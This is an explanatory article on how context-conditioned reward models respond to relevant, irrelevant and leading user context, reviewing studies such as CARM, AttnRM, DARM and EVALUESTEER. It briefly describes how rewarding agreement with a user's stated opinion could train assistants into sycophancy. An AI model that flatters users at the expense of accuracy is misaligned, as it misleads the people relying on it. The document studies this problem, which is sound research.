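# How Irrelevant and Leading Context Shifts Context-Conditioned Reward Models

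## Reward models that read context, and how to tell when context misleads them

A reward model takes a request and a candidate answer and returns a number meant to represent the answer's quality. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because people cannot rate every answer an assistant writes during training. They fit the model to a limited set of human judgments, and it then does the rating. Some reward models instead take two answers to the same request and pick one. Developers also prompt general language models to grade answers, and such a grader is called an LLM (large language model) judge.

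Context-conditioned reward models score an answer using both the request and added context, such as a profile of the user, notes from earlier conversations, a goal, or an opinion the user has just stated. The same answer can therefore score well for one person and poorly for another. The weakness of these models is that the score can also change when the context gives no reason for a change.

### Pairs, scores and margins

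Training starts from pairs. An annotator reads a request and two answers and marks the better one. To turn such marks into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(q, y) for the score of answer y to request q. The probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(q, a) − R(q, b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

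The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a scores 2.0 and b scores 1.2. The difference, or margin, is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69 people in 100 would pick a. If the annotator picked a, the training step raises a's score slightly and lowers b's. If the annotator picked b, the step lowers a's score and raises b's, and it is more than twice as large, because its size depends on the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected (0.69 rather than 0.31).

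The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes no prediction, and a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) therefore measure a reward model's error on these margins rather than on raw scores.

Developers use a finished reward model in two main ways, and *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests both. In best-of-N selection, the assistant writes N answers to one request (16 in these tests), the reward model scores each, and the highest-scoring answer is used. This leaves the assistant itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A reward model's mistake therefore leads to one bad pick in best-of-N selection, but reinforcement learning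 can train the assistant to keep giving similar bad answers.

The case for adding context begins with how often annotators disagree. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates as low as about 65% when two people choose between the same two answers, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Some of that is carelessness, but some of it comes from requests that leave out what the choice depends on. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the asker is a doctor, and an annotator who does not know has to guess. Pitis and colleagues split the resulting error in two. Let c be the user's true context and ĉ the one the model assumes:

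error in the margin ≤ (error when judging under c) + (change in the estimated margin from c to ĉ).

Supplying the true context removes the second term but leaves the first, which is the model's skill at judging when given the context. A model that is poor at this can do worse with context than without it.

User profiles can make a reward model more accurate. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, trained a reward model on logs from a Chinese AI assistant and tested it on 800 pairs of answers where the user's choice was known. Without a profile, the model matched the user's choice on 76.9% of pairs. With a short profile covering seven facets, including age, region, schooling and how readily the user gives likes and dislikes, it matched 81.9%; human annotators matched 82.7%. Accuracy rose from 62% to 76% in the 200 pairs decided by style, and by six points in those decided by long-term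 preference. The profile did not change accuracy where the better answer reflected a correct reading of the user's current state or underlying need, because the dialogue already showed what mattered.

### Relevant, irrelevant and leading context

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to "What are the side effects of ibuprofen?" The plain answer lists the common effects and the warning signs in everyday words. The clinical answer adds frequencies, contraindications and drug interactions. The soothing answer calls the drug safe for nearly everyone and leaves out stomach bleeding. For an unknown user, the plain answer is probably the best and the soothing one the worst, but a sentence about the user could change that ranking.

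| Added context | Kind, for this request | Proper effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm a nurse on a surgical ward." | Relevant | The clinical answer moves ahead of the plain one |
| "I like jazz." | Irrelevant | None |
| "I'm sure it's harmless." | Leading | The soothing answer gains nothing |

Relevant context changes which answer is better, while irrelevant context is added information that should not affect the choice. Leading context signals which answer the user believes or hopes for, without giving evidence that it is right. Leading context is the hardest to handle because it is on topic. A good answer might well respond to the user's confidence, for example by first saying that ibuprofen is safe for most people at low doses and then naming the exceptions, but it still has to mention stomach bleeding. Real remarks often mix leading and relevant context. For example, "I've taken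 it for ten years with no trouble" suggests that the user hopes for a reassuring answer, but it also gives a little evidence about this user.

Each of the three labels depends on both the context and the request. "I like jazz" is useful when a user asks for a record to play at dinner, and the nurse's job is irrelevant when the request is for the capital of Mongolia. A reward model therefore has to judge each fact against each request and cannot rely on a list of good and bad kinds of context. Pitis and colleagues built training data for the relevant case, using pairs in which changing the context reverses which answer is better.

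Work on assistants already includes a requirement for handling irrelevant context. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studies persona prompts, which open with something like "You are an expert in math". One of its three requirements, robustness, is that attributes irrelevant to the task should not affect performance. Relevance depends on the task, so the name Gustavo is irrelevant to a mathematics problem, while "uneducated person" is relevant. The test subtracts the model's score without a persona from its score with each irrelevant persona and keeps the lowest result, which is zero for a robust model. Using the lowest result matters because an average could hide a drop caused by a single persona.

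Across nine open-weight models and 27 tasks, adding irrelevant details such as names and favourite colours to an assistant's persona lowered its performance on questions with checkable answers by as much as nearly 30 percentage points. This figure does not transfer to reward models, because the models were answering questions rather than scoring answers, and the persona described the assistant rather than the user. Reward models should still be unaffected by irrelevant context, so the margin between two answers should not change when it is added. However, it is harder to label which context is irrelevant for a reward model. A name is clearly irrelevant to algebra, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a user's age bears on a question about holiday plans.

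### Three ways to measure a shift

Write R(q, c, y) for the score of answer y when the model also receives context c. Three quantities describe what c did.

- The score shift is the change in one answer's score, R(q, c, y) − R(q, y).
- The margin change is the change in the difference between two answers' scores. It equals the score shift of the first answer minus the score shift of the second.
- The flip rate is the share of answer pairs, over a whole test set, whose winner changes when c is added.

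Suppose that adding "I like jazz" lowers the scores of the earlier two answers from 2.0 and 1.2 to 0.9 and 0.1. Both scores shift by −1.1, but the margin is still 0.8, so the predicted preference for the first answer is still 69%. Now suppose that adding "I'm sure it's harmless" instead lowers the first answer from 2.0 to 1.4 and raises the second from 1.2 to 1.6. These shifts are smaller, −0.6 and +0.4, but because they go in opposite directions, the margin falls from +0.8 to −0.2 and the predicted preference for the first answer drops from 69% to 45%. Ranking the two cases by average score shift would put the jazz example first, even though only the second example changes which answer wins.

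The equal drop is mostly harmless when scores are compared only within one request and one context. Best-of-N still picks the same answer. In reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every score for a given prompt also leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged, because the algorithm learns from which answers did better than others. The drop causes harm when someone compares scores across prompts or users. A developer who keeps only answers scoring above 1.0 would throw out both answers for the jazz lover and keep both for everybody else. A developer who averages scores by user group would conclude that the assistant serves jazz lovers badly.

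An LLM judge's ratings can also shift in level while the differences between them stay steadier. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) paraphrased a judge's instructions and had it rate 5,280 items again on a scale from 0 to 3. Average ratings moved by 0.04 to 0.27, depending on the quality being rated. The study's paired effects were steadier, and all four kept their direction. The study changed the judge's instructions rather than information about a user, so it doesn't show that user context behaves the same way.

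Flip rates need a baseline, because some verdicts change even when the context stays the same. Hong and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two answers changed their reward model's verdict in 9.3% of comparisons, and they averaged over both orders to cancel the effect. People were less consistent in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where 87 people compared answers to queries they had once put to ChatGPT. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. A flip rate also depends on how close the pairs were to begin with, since a margin change of −1.0 overturns a lead of 0.8 but not a lead of 3. A flip is an error only when the context was irrelevant or leading. For the nurse, the reward model should flip its verdict between the plain and clinical answers.

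### Framing in people

Reward models learn from human choices, which can change with the wording of a question. A well-known demonstration is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which respondents choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The other version describes the same outcomes as deaths, so that 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. When the text described lives saved, 72% of respondents chose the certain option, compared with 22% when it described deaths. Psychologists call this the framing effect.

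In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the ratings used to train reward models often do not record settled preferences. They ran a small survey to test whether wording affects such ratings. Fifteen participants rated two pairs of prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 100, with each pair making the same request in different words. One pair asked how to reverse-engineer an app, first on behalf of "a security researcher" and then from someone "studying penetration testing". Across the two pairs, the average rating differed by 17.7 points between versions.

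That is weak evidence, because fifteen people and two pairs cannot support a general estimate. Only one pair gave a statistically significant difference, at p = 0.025, which only just meets the threshold under a standard correction for two tests. It is also hard to see how the average shift could be so large when only two people (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on any pair, unless nearly everyone else moved by just under 15. Ghafouri and colleagues say that they did not design the survey as a controlled experiment.

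Their reanalysis of a larger dataset is stronger evidence. Up to 100 annotators had rated three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, and in 16.7% of 281 cases, one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. For the reverse-engineering pair, 22.2% of annotators shifted that much, but the average barely changed (48.2 against 49.3) because they shifted in both directions. An average can therefore hide the effect of framing, just as it can hide a flipped pair. However, annotators might reasonably disagree that the prompts were equivalent, since another pair contrasted ignoring a reactor's alarms with suppressing its automatic shutdown.

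A model can respond to a frame without changing its choice. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave a problem in gain and loss wordings to Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. Jev picked the certain option in every response under the gain wording and in 97% under the loss wording, but the probability it gave to the risky option was about 34 percentage points higher under the loss wording. A margin change that large could have changed the choice on a problem where the two options started closer together. In an adapted version of the problem, the probability moved about 11 points the other way, so the direction of the effect also depended on the particular text.

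### How context brings framing back in

Context is supposed to fix part of this problem. An annotator who knows that the asker is a nurse has less to guess, and much of wording's influence comes through such guesses. But context has its own wording, which can affect the score in addition to the wording of the request and the answer. "I'm a nurse", "I work on a hospital ward" and "as a medical professional, I know my drugs" carry nearly the same information for a question about ibuprofen, yet nothing in the Bradley-Terry formula forces a reward model to treat them alike. Context also tends to persist. A single profile may accompany hundreds of requests, and most of its lines are irrelevant to most of them.

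Hong and colleagues replaced the profile with a placebo, meaningless text of the same kind, and accuracy changed by 0.1 points. Reversing all seven facets changed it by 7.26 points. So their reward model responds to a profile's content and hardly at all to its presence alone.

A second, less reassuring test by Hong and colleagues compared answers written with the user's profile against answers written without it. The reward model chose the profile-free answer 62.5% of the time when it had no access to the profile and 54.8% of the time when it had the true profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that shift, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that the match between profile and user causes it. The other 43%, some 3 points, remained even though the scrambled profile did not describe the user. Part of this remainder may be chance overlap, since many users share the most common facets,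 but part may come from profile text changing the score regardless of whom it describes.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows a clearer tilt toward answers that use the context. The paper tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on general preferences, on pairs of answers, one written with the user's stored memories and one without. With the memories in its input, the model chose the personalised answer in 81.1% of pairs, while users chose it in 45.0%. Without them, it leaned toward the unpersonalised answer. It matched users' choices in 58.8% of pairs without the memories and 52.9% with them, and always choosing the unpersonalised answer would have matched 55.0%. The gap between the model and users would probably be smaller on everyday requests, because the test covered 291 pairs in which users had strong preferences, drawn from pairs selected because the memories had changed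 the answer a lot. One plausible explanation for the tilt is that an answer that repeats a fact from the input looks like a better fit, whether or not the user wanted that fact mentioned.

Ma and colleagues similarly found that general reward models were less accurate with raw user histories pasted into their input than with no history. They attributed the drop to a mismatch with training, since the models had learned from requests and answers and had never had to work out which parts of a history mattered.

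A test for leading context compares "I'm sure it's harmless" with its opposite, "I'm sure it's dangerous", while keeping the facts about ibuprofen fixed, and checks whether the margin between the plain answer and the soothing one follows the user's opinion. Placebo text would not reveal this effect, because it has no meaningful content about the drug. If the margin does follow the opinion, and the scores are used to train an assistant, the assistant will probably become sycophantic, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that sycophancy increases in assistants when a matching user profile sits close to the question.

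## Training a reward model to follow context

Before 2024, researchers had little open data for training reward models to use context. One earlier dataset attached a context to each pair of answers, but the context barely mattered. The nine models that Pitis and colleagues tried on its test set matched the labels 80 to 95% of the time without seeing the context. Pitis and colleagues therefore built and released pairs in which the context alone determines which answer is better.

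### Pairs in which the context decides

The resulting dataset, called reasonable preference reversal (RPR), has over 20,000 examples. Each contains a request, a context and two answers, one of them marked better. The examples come in pairs that share a request and both answers but have different contexts, and the better answer changes with the context.

In one example, the user requests a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Answer A covers vitamin C, manganese and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. Answer B covers sales, consumer choice and supply chains. If the context is a criterion that favors nutritional facts and history, A wins, and if it favors the economic impact on the food industry, B wins. A second version of the data replaces each criterion with a short scenario, in which a high-school student is either finishing a project for a nutrition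 class or preparing for a business studies competition. The scenarios imply the criterion without stating it, so the reward model must infer what the student needs.

A reward model that reads only the answers ranks them the same way in both halves of a pair, so it is right once and wrong once. Its accuracy is 50%, and any accuracy above that comes from the context.

Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write the data. They gave it about 42,000 requests from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, after removing every request that had an explicitly correct answer. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo proposed two criteria that reasonable people might hold and wrote a good answer to suit each. The researchers told it to avoid direct opposites such as "short" and "detailed". Several rounds of automatic filtering left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers then judged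 100 examples of each version without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The labels are therefore sound, but Pitis and colleagues concede that they achieved this by making the right answer rather easy to see once the context is known.

### Where irrelevant context enters the error bound

The case for this training rests on the two-part bound on a reward model's error, which takes one line to derive. Write D(c) for the true margin between two answers when the user's context is c, and E(c) for the reward model's estimate of it. If the model assumes context ĉ instead, its error is

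D(c) − E(ĉ) = [D(c) − E(c)] + [E(c) − E(ĉ)].

The bound holds because the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes. We call the size of the first bracket the judging error and the size of the second the guessing error.

Suppose that for the nurse who asks about ibuprofen, the true margin of the plain answer over the clinical one is −1.0. A reward model that assumes an ordinary reader estimates +0.8, but would estimate −0.6 if given her job. Its total error is 1.8, of which 0.4 is judging error and 1.4 is guessing error. Including her job in the context removes the guessing error.

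Irrelevant context increases the judging error. For example, if an ordinary reader adds "I like jazz", the true margin stays at +0.8, but the model's estimate drops from +0.8 to +0.1. The reader supplied the remark and it is true, so the model had nothing to guess, and the new error of 0.7 is all judging error. Adding context reduces the total error only if the guessing error falls by more than the judging error rises.

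Pitis and colleagues also describe the two extremes of how specific a context can be. With no context, the guessing error is zero and all the error comes from judgment. With a context as specific as "The preferred response is A", judging is trivial, and the difficulty is in working out that this is the context. A user who writes "I'm fairly sure it's A" supplies a context that looks much like the second. In the bound, c stands for what the user really wants, so following it is always right. A mistaken belief about ibuprofen is not something the user wants, and the bound has no separate term for it.

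### Results from 2024 and after

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral RM, an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model, to make a context-aware reward model (CARM). The table compares its accuracy with that of the original model and of GPT-4 Turbo as an LLM judge, all with context supplied. Multifaceted Bench is a separate dataset in which the context is a system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives an assistant. In the last two rows, the added criterion asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor answers higher, so a model that followed it would disagree with the labels.

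| Test | Mistral RM | CARM | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal pairs, criteria | 86.7% | 98.5% | 90.1% |
| Reversal pairs, scenarios | 74.9% | 96.2% | 74.8% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9% | 78.7% | 64.0% |
| Poor answers wanted, Preference Bench (lower is better) | 50.5% | 29.3% | 30.9% |
| Poor answers wanted, Chatbot Arena (lower is better) | 64.8% | 51.8% | 39.3% |

Existing models already used context on the reversal pairs. They all scored about 50% without context and between 68% and 93% with a criterion. Scenarios helped less, because the model had to infer the criterion from them. CARM's accuracy fell to 80.3% when the context was a whole user profile.

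Existing models also largely failed to follow context that contradicted their default preferences. Without context, Mistral RM matched 77.6% of real users' choices between two answers in Chatbot Arena. When instructed to favour poor answers, it still matched 64.8%, whereas reversing all its choices would have lowered agreement to about 22%. When instructed to rate at random, which should give 50% agreement, it still matched 80.8% of the labels on Preference Bench, the test set whose context barely matters. Fine-tuning cut that to 54.2%.

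The large gains on reversal pairs come from test data that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the same way as the training data. The 10.8-point gain on Multifaceted Bench is a better guide to how well the gains generalize. Results are less encouraging on Chatbot Arena, which has no recorded contexts, so GPT-4 wrote them. When GPT-4 saw only the request and the two answers, its context raised CARM's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had picked, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but a context written from the label partly reveals the label.

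These figures describe 2024 models, but later tests confirm that context helps and that reward models still miss much of it. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested four LLM judges, including GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two fine-tuned reward models on data balanced so that a model without context should score at chance. Adding the user's values or preferred style raised accuracy, and the LLM judges gained more from values than from style. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges classify requests as safe or unsafe. Explaining slang and events too recent for the judges' training raised their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06 on average. But when the instructions redefined what counts as unsafe, the judges mostly kept applying the definition learned in training.

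A third test shows that a model can depend heavily on context without following the preferences it describes. Some personalised reward models receive a user's past choices, with the chosen and rejected answers labelled. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped those labels, so that the history described a user with the opposite taste. Only 14.05% of the previously correct verdicts changed, even though the history had a large effect on accuracy. On one dataset, it raised a Qwen-based model's accuracy on its training pairs from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on cues such as which questions the user had asked before. Their remedy turns each past choice into a small change to the model's weights, and swapping the labels reverses the direction of that change. This method raised accuracy by up to 5.85 points over the best earlier methods.

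### What reversal pairs teach

In the reversal data, the context always determines which response is better, so training always rewards the model for letting the context shift the margin. Whether CARM also learned to keep the margin steady when the context is irrelevant depends on the rest of its training data. The full mixture had 20,334 reversal examples and 13,333 ordinary pairs from UltraFeedback. Pitis and colleagues attached a phrase to each UltraFeedback pair, drawn at random from a list of 16. Some phrases describe a good answer in general terms. Others, such as "N/A", "Overall quality" and "The Assistant is a state-of-the-art chatbot", carry no information about which answer is better.

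Those generic phrases are the closest thing in the mixture to context that a reward model should ignore. But there are only 16 of them, they are fixed and easy to recognise, and none mentions the user's life or opinions or the topic of the request. A model could learn to skip them without learning to ignore irrelevant personal details, such as a taste for jazz when the question is about ibuprofen.

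Pitis and colleagues trained the same base model on four data mixtures, but their results don't show how much the generic phrases helped. Both mixtures with reversal pairs also included the UltraFeedback pairs, which contain those phrases, so no run used reversal pairs alone. The results do show that reversal pairs improve transfer. On three datasets outside all the mixtures, the mixture of reversal pairs and UltraFeedback scored 0.9 to 2.6 points higher than one that replaced the reversal pairs with two other context-conditioned datasets.

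Judging from the make-up of the data, this training rewards responding to context and gives the model almost no practice in disregarding it. Requests with a correct answer were removed, so a model trained on the reversal pairs also never sees leading context in which a user is confident of something false. Pitis and colleagues aimed to build a model that follows context, and they did not test for either effect.

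### Context neglect

The opposite failure is context neglect, in which a reward model scores the answer almost as if nothing had come before it. Two teams have proposed explanations and fixes. Both use "context" to mean everything before the answer, including the request and earlier turns, not just the added information about a user discussed so far.

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then measured the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the current step. At the final position, where the model computes its score, the context received between 5% and 22% of the attention, depending on the layer. Two markers with no meaning of their own, at the start and end of the context, received at least 60%. Deleting the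 first 90% of the context lowered accuracy only from 72.0% to 68.5%.

That last figure somewhat overstates how much the model ignores context. The deletion started at the beginning, so it left the end of the conversation, where the user's latest request usually is. Dou and colleagues found that relevant passages cluster there, and they say this pattern teaches the model to overlook the rest. In their case studies, however, they edited key parts of a context so that a good answer no longer fitted, yet the answer's score stayed high.

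Their method, AttnRM, adds two terms to the usual training objective. During training the model maximises

log σ(margin) + β · (average attention to context) − γ · (unevenness of that attention),

with the attention terms averaged over the two answers, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. The unevenness term stops the model from meeting the target by fixing on a few words. A separate language model, the verifier, first marks which segments of the context bear on the answer, and the two extra terms apply only to those segments.

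Average accuracy rose modestly, from 58.80% to 60.74%, across four test sets unlike the training data. The effect on trained assistants was larger, especially in summarising, where a judge has to check the answer against a source text. The AttnRM assistant won 62% of summary comparisons against an assistant trained with the ordinary reward model, and lost 29%. On helpfulness, it won 38%, lost 22% and tied the rest.

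Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, found that some training pairs encourage the model to ignore the context because the better answer would be better in almost any context. A pair's training step shrinks as the model gives the rejected answer a lower probability. If features of the answers alone, such as length, produce a margin of 3, that probability is about 0.05, a tenth of its value at a margin of zero, and the pair teaches the model little about the context's role. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that the large difference in length between refusals and full answers limited what legal reward models learned. Balancing lengths improved the models substantially.

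DARM, short for distribution-aware reward modeling, adds a term that maximises the conditional mutual information between the context and the score, given the answer:

I(C; R | Y) = H(R | Y) − H(R | Y, C).

Here C is the context, R is the score, Y is the answer, and H measures uncertainty. The quantity is large when knowing the context greatly reduces uncertainty about a given answer's score, and zero when the score depends on the answer alone. Liu and colleagues report that their method scores answers more accurately and consistently than strong baselines, on data both like and unlike the training set, and that it leads to better-aligned assistants after reinforcement learning.

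### How a cure for neglect can let noise in

DARM's added term doesn't distinguish relevant context from irrelevant context. A reward model that computes one fixed score for each context and answer has no uncertainty left once both are known, so H(R | Y, C) drops out. Maximising the rest makes an answer's score vary more across contexts, and this variation counts whether the score changes because the user is a nurse or because the user likes jazz. The ordinary preference loss counteracts this only where the training pairs show that the change was wrong. The term can even grow without changing any rankings, since a context that lowers both answers' scores equally makes the scores more dependent on context but leaves the margin between them unchanged.

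AttnRM is exposed to the same problem if its attention term covers the whole context. Dou and colleagues tested this by training a version without the verifier, which raised attention across the whole context. Excluding ties, the assistant trained with this version beat the standard one in 57.5% of comparisons on familiar prompts, against 63.8% when GPT-4o marked the relevant segments. On unfamiliar prompts the gap was smaller, 62.8% against 65.1%, and it vanished when a weaker verifier, Llama 3.1 8B, did the marking. Dou and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced noise. The verifier also shifts the hard part of the problem, deciding what is relevant, to another model. Win rates would not reveal whether the reward model's margin between responses shifts when someone adds an irrelevant line to the context.

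Other researchers make the score depend less on the answer alone. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) splits the score into a part that depends only on the answer and a part that depends on the prompt, and uses the first to prioritise training pairs. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to tie preferences to the intent of the prompt, because penalising length or an agreeable tone one at a time gives the model no reason to read the prompt. Neither method settles which parts of the prompt should affect the score. Training that holds the score steady while the context changes addresses that question directly.

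A reward model can use relevant context and still ignore irrelevant context, at least in easy cases. Alloula and colleagues also gave their judges explanations shuffled from other requests, and performance hardly dropped, although the right explanations had helped. But a remark about the user is harder to ignore than the definition of a slang word that isn't in the request, because context-conditioned data mostly teaches these models that such remarks are relevant.

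## Finding the relevant lines in a long user profile

Someone who asks about ibuprofen may have a hundred-line profile in which only one line, about a stomach ulcer, is relevant. A reward model given the whole profile has to use that line to rank responses and ignore the other ninety-nine.

### How EVALUESTEER builds its users and answers

Kshitish Ghate and colleagues built *EVALUESTEER* to test this skill under controlled conditions. Their users come from the World Values Survey, an international poll of beliefs about religion, family, politics and trust. They placed about 94,000 respondents on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first. They picked 18 combinations of values, such as "Religious + Materialist", and chose one real respondent with varied answers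 to represent each. A template turned every survey answer into a sentence, such as "God is not important in my life" or "I believe most people can be trusted", giving about 200 sentences per user.

The style half of a profile is much shorter. Ghate and colleagues chose four dimensions (length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth) with two settings each, which gives 16 four-sentence style profiles. Pairing these with each of the 18 value profiles produced 288 users.

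The researchers matched 24 survey items to questions people had asked chat assistants. For instance, they matched the item on God's importance to "Should I believe in God?" GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question, one leaning toward each end of the survey item, without mentioning the survey. It then rewrote both answers for each setting of each style dimension. The long versions averaged 218 words and the short ones 49.

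Take one question and one style dimension, say length. There are four answers, because each of the two stances has a long and a short version, and four answers form six pairs. In four of those pairs the stances differ, and the correct choice is normally the answer that fits the user's values. In the other two, both answers take the same stance, and the correct choice is the one in the user's preferred style. The total is therefore

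24 questions × 4 style dimensions × 6 pairs × 288 users = 165,888 comparisons.

That number comes from only 576 distinct pairs of answers, since the test reuses the same pairs for every user. The test therefore covers many users but a rather narrow range of questions.

The comparisons used six reward models: four LLM judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and two fine-tuned classifiers (Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Qwen-3-8B).

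### What the six models scored

With no information about the user, accuracy was 42%, below the 50% that Ghate and colleagues expected from balanced data. They do not explain the shortfall, but the study's design suggests that it comes mainly from the pairs that differ in stance. Half of the style profiles prefer each setting, so a judge without user information should get half of the pure style pairs right, whichever setting it favors. On stance, all six models leaned secular without context, and the sampled users probably disagreed with them more often than not. Reward models in general may have this problem. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that they fit several demographic groups poorly and that steering them through the prompt did not fix it.

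Values alone or style alone raised accuracy by about 12 points on average. With the full profile, the best model reached about 75%. The table gives accuracy for two of the LLM judges with the full profile, on pairs that vary in confidence. In the "values first" and "style first" columns, the prompt specified which should take priority if the two conflicted.

| Judge | No priority stated | Values first | Style first |
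|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.4% | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, reasoning first | 70.8% | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6% | 71.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning first | 70.0% | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Small differences in these figures deserve little weight, because the published breakdown gives the same averages, to within a hundredth of a point, for three of the four style dimensions. Separate measurements would rarely match that closely.

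Reasoning-first (chain-of-thought) prompts instructed the judge to write out its reasoning before choosing, beginning with which parts of the profile bear on the question. When values mattered, this improved GPT-4.1-Mini by 5 to 6 points and Qwen by 2 to 4. It helped little with style, where there are only four lines to read. Gemini and Llama did not improve. Ghate and colleagues attribute Gemini's result to their own settings, which switched off its built-in reasoning and capped its output at 800 tokens. They suspect that Llama was poor at recognising which values were relevant.

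All six are small or fast models from 2024 and 2025, so a stronger judge might well pass 75%.

### What the near-perfect score measures

*EVALUESTEER* reports a score above 99% for judging with only the relevant value and style lines, compared with that 75%. The evidence doesn't quite support attributing the whole 25-point gap to the roughly 200 unneeded lines.

Ghate and colleagues kept a conversation only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time from the relevant lines alone. This filter removes answers that fail to express the intended stance or style. Three annotators rated 200 of the answers and found 98.6% acceptable on average. But the filter also guarantees GPT-4.1 a near-perfect score, whatever it would have scored on unfiltered conversations.

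GPT-4.1 also isn't one of the six models, and none of the eleven prompt settings gives those six only the relevant lines. Each setting includes the whole value list, the whole style list, both or neither. The comparison therefore sets weaker judges with long profiles against a stronger judge with a short one, on questions selected for the stronger judge's success. GPT-4.1-Mini might have scored 99% with only the relevant lines, or 90%, so it is unclear how much of the 25-point gap comes from the extra lines.

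### Distraction, length or conflict

If most of the gap is real, a long profile could cause it in several ways. Other lines might distract the model by pointing toward the wrong answer. The relevant line might be hard to find among 200, even if the others are neutral. Or the profile might contain conflicting instructions, as when a user's values favour one answer and their taste in style favours the other.

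Conflict is the easiest to check because the design fixes how often it occurs. Exactly one of the six pairs for each question and style dimension sets the user's values against their style. A judge that lost every one of those pairs and won the rest would score 83%. The best models reached about 75%, so at least eight points of their loss came from pairs without conflict. Telling the judge to put values first also barely helped, adding less than a point for both judges in the table unless they reasoned first.

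When the prompt stated no priority, the models chose the preferred style over the preferred values in the conflict pairs by 32.8 points on average, and Skywork-Qwen did so by 46.6 points. Ghate and colleagues tested whether the unequal lengths caused this, since four plain style sentences might stand out against 200 statements of belief. They cut the profile down to four value statements and four style statements, with at least one value statement relevant to the question, and the models still favoured style.

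That control shows that imbalance alone does not fully explain the style preference. It cannot measure how much a long profile reduces accuracy, because it covers only the conflict pairs. It also does not remove distraction, since up to three of the four value statements may be irrelevant.

It also leaves the answers unchanged, and their differences in style are much more obvious than their differences in values. The researchers told GPT-4o to make the styles contrast as much as possible, so a long answer is more than four times the length of a short one. They told it to express the stance implicitly, and in some pairs the "misaligned" answer is merely more neutral than the other. The profile also states style preferences more directly. "They prefer warm, friendly responses" describes the answer the user wants, while "God is not important in my life" describes the user, and the judge has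 to infer what that implies for the answer. A preference for style could therefore mean that models give too little weight to values, or only that they followed the clearer signal. *Deep Value Benchmark* found a similar pattern with a different design, which separates deep values from the surface preferences that usually accompany them. Nine widely used models generalised the surface preference, and they still did so more often than not when told to follow the deeper value.

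By a rough calculation, most of the remaining loss comes from the value lines, the long half of the profile. A judge with only the style lines can't know the user's stance, so it would score about 67% at best, by getting all of the style pairs and half of the others right. A judge with only the value lines would score about 83% at best. Both figures assume that all six pairs count in every setting, as the published totals imply. On the pairs that vary in confidence, GPT-4.1-Mini scored 60.6% with the style lines, about 6 points short. With the value lines it scored 67.4% even after reasoning first, about 16 points short. For Gemini the shortfalls were about 4 and 20 points. This pattern fits distraction and length equally well, and it also fits the extra inference that value lines require.

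The printed examples favour distraction as an explanation, although the distracting lines are not entirely irrelevant. One user said that God was unimportant, but also that the only acceptable religion was their own and that children should learn religious faith at home. When asked to choose an answer to "Should I believe in God?" for this user, GPT-4.1-Mini picked the faith-affirming one. When it reasoned first, it quoted the line about God and picked the more secular answer. The other religious lines are some evidence about what the user would like to read, but the judge had to recognise that only the line about God settled the question.

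In another example, about abortion, GPT-4.1-Mini chose correctly after weighing the user's views on religious faith, working mothers, freedom and many other topics. It never mentioned the user's survey answer on abortion in its reasoning, though that was the most relevant line in the profile. The guess was reasonable because people's beliefs tend to be correlated, but the same reasoning would fail for a user with an unusual mix of opinions.

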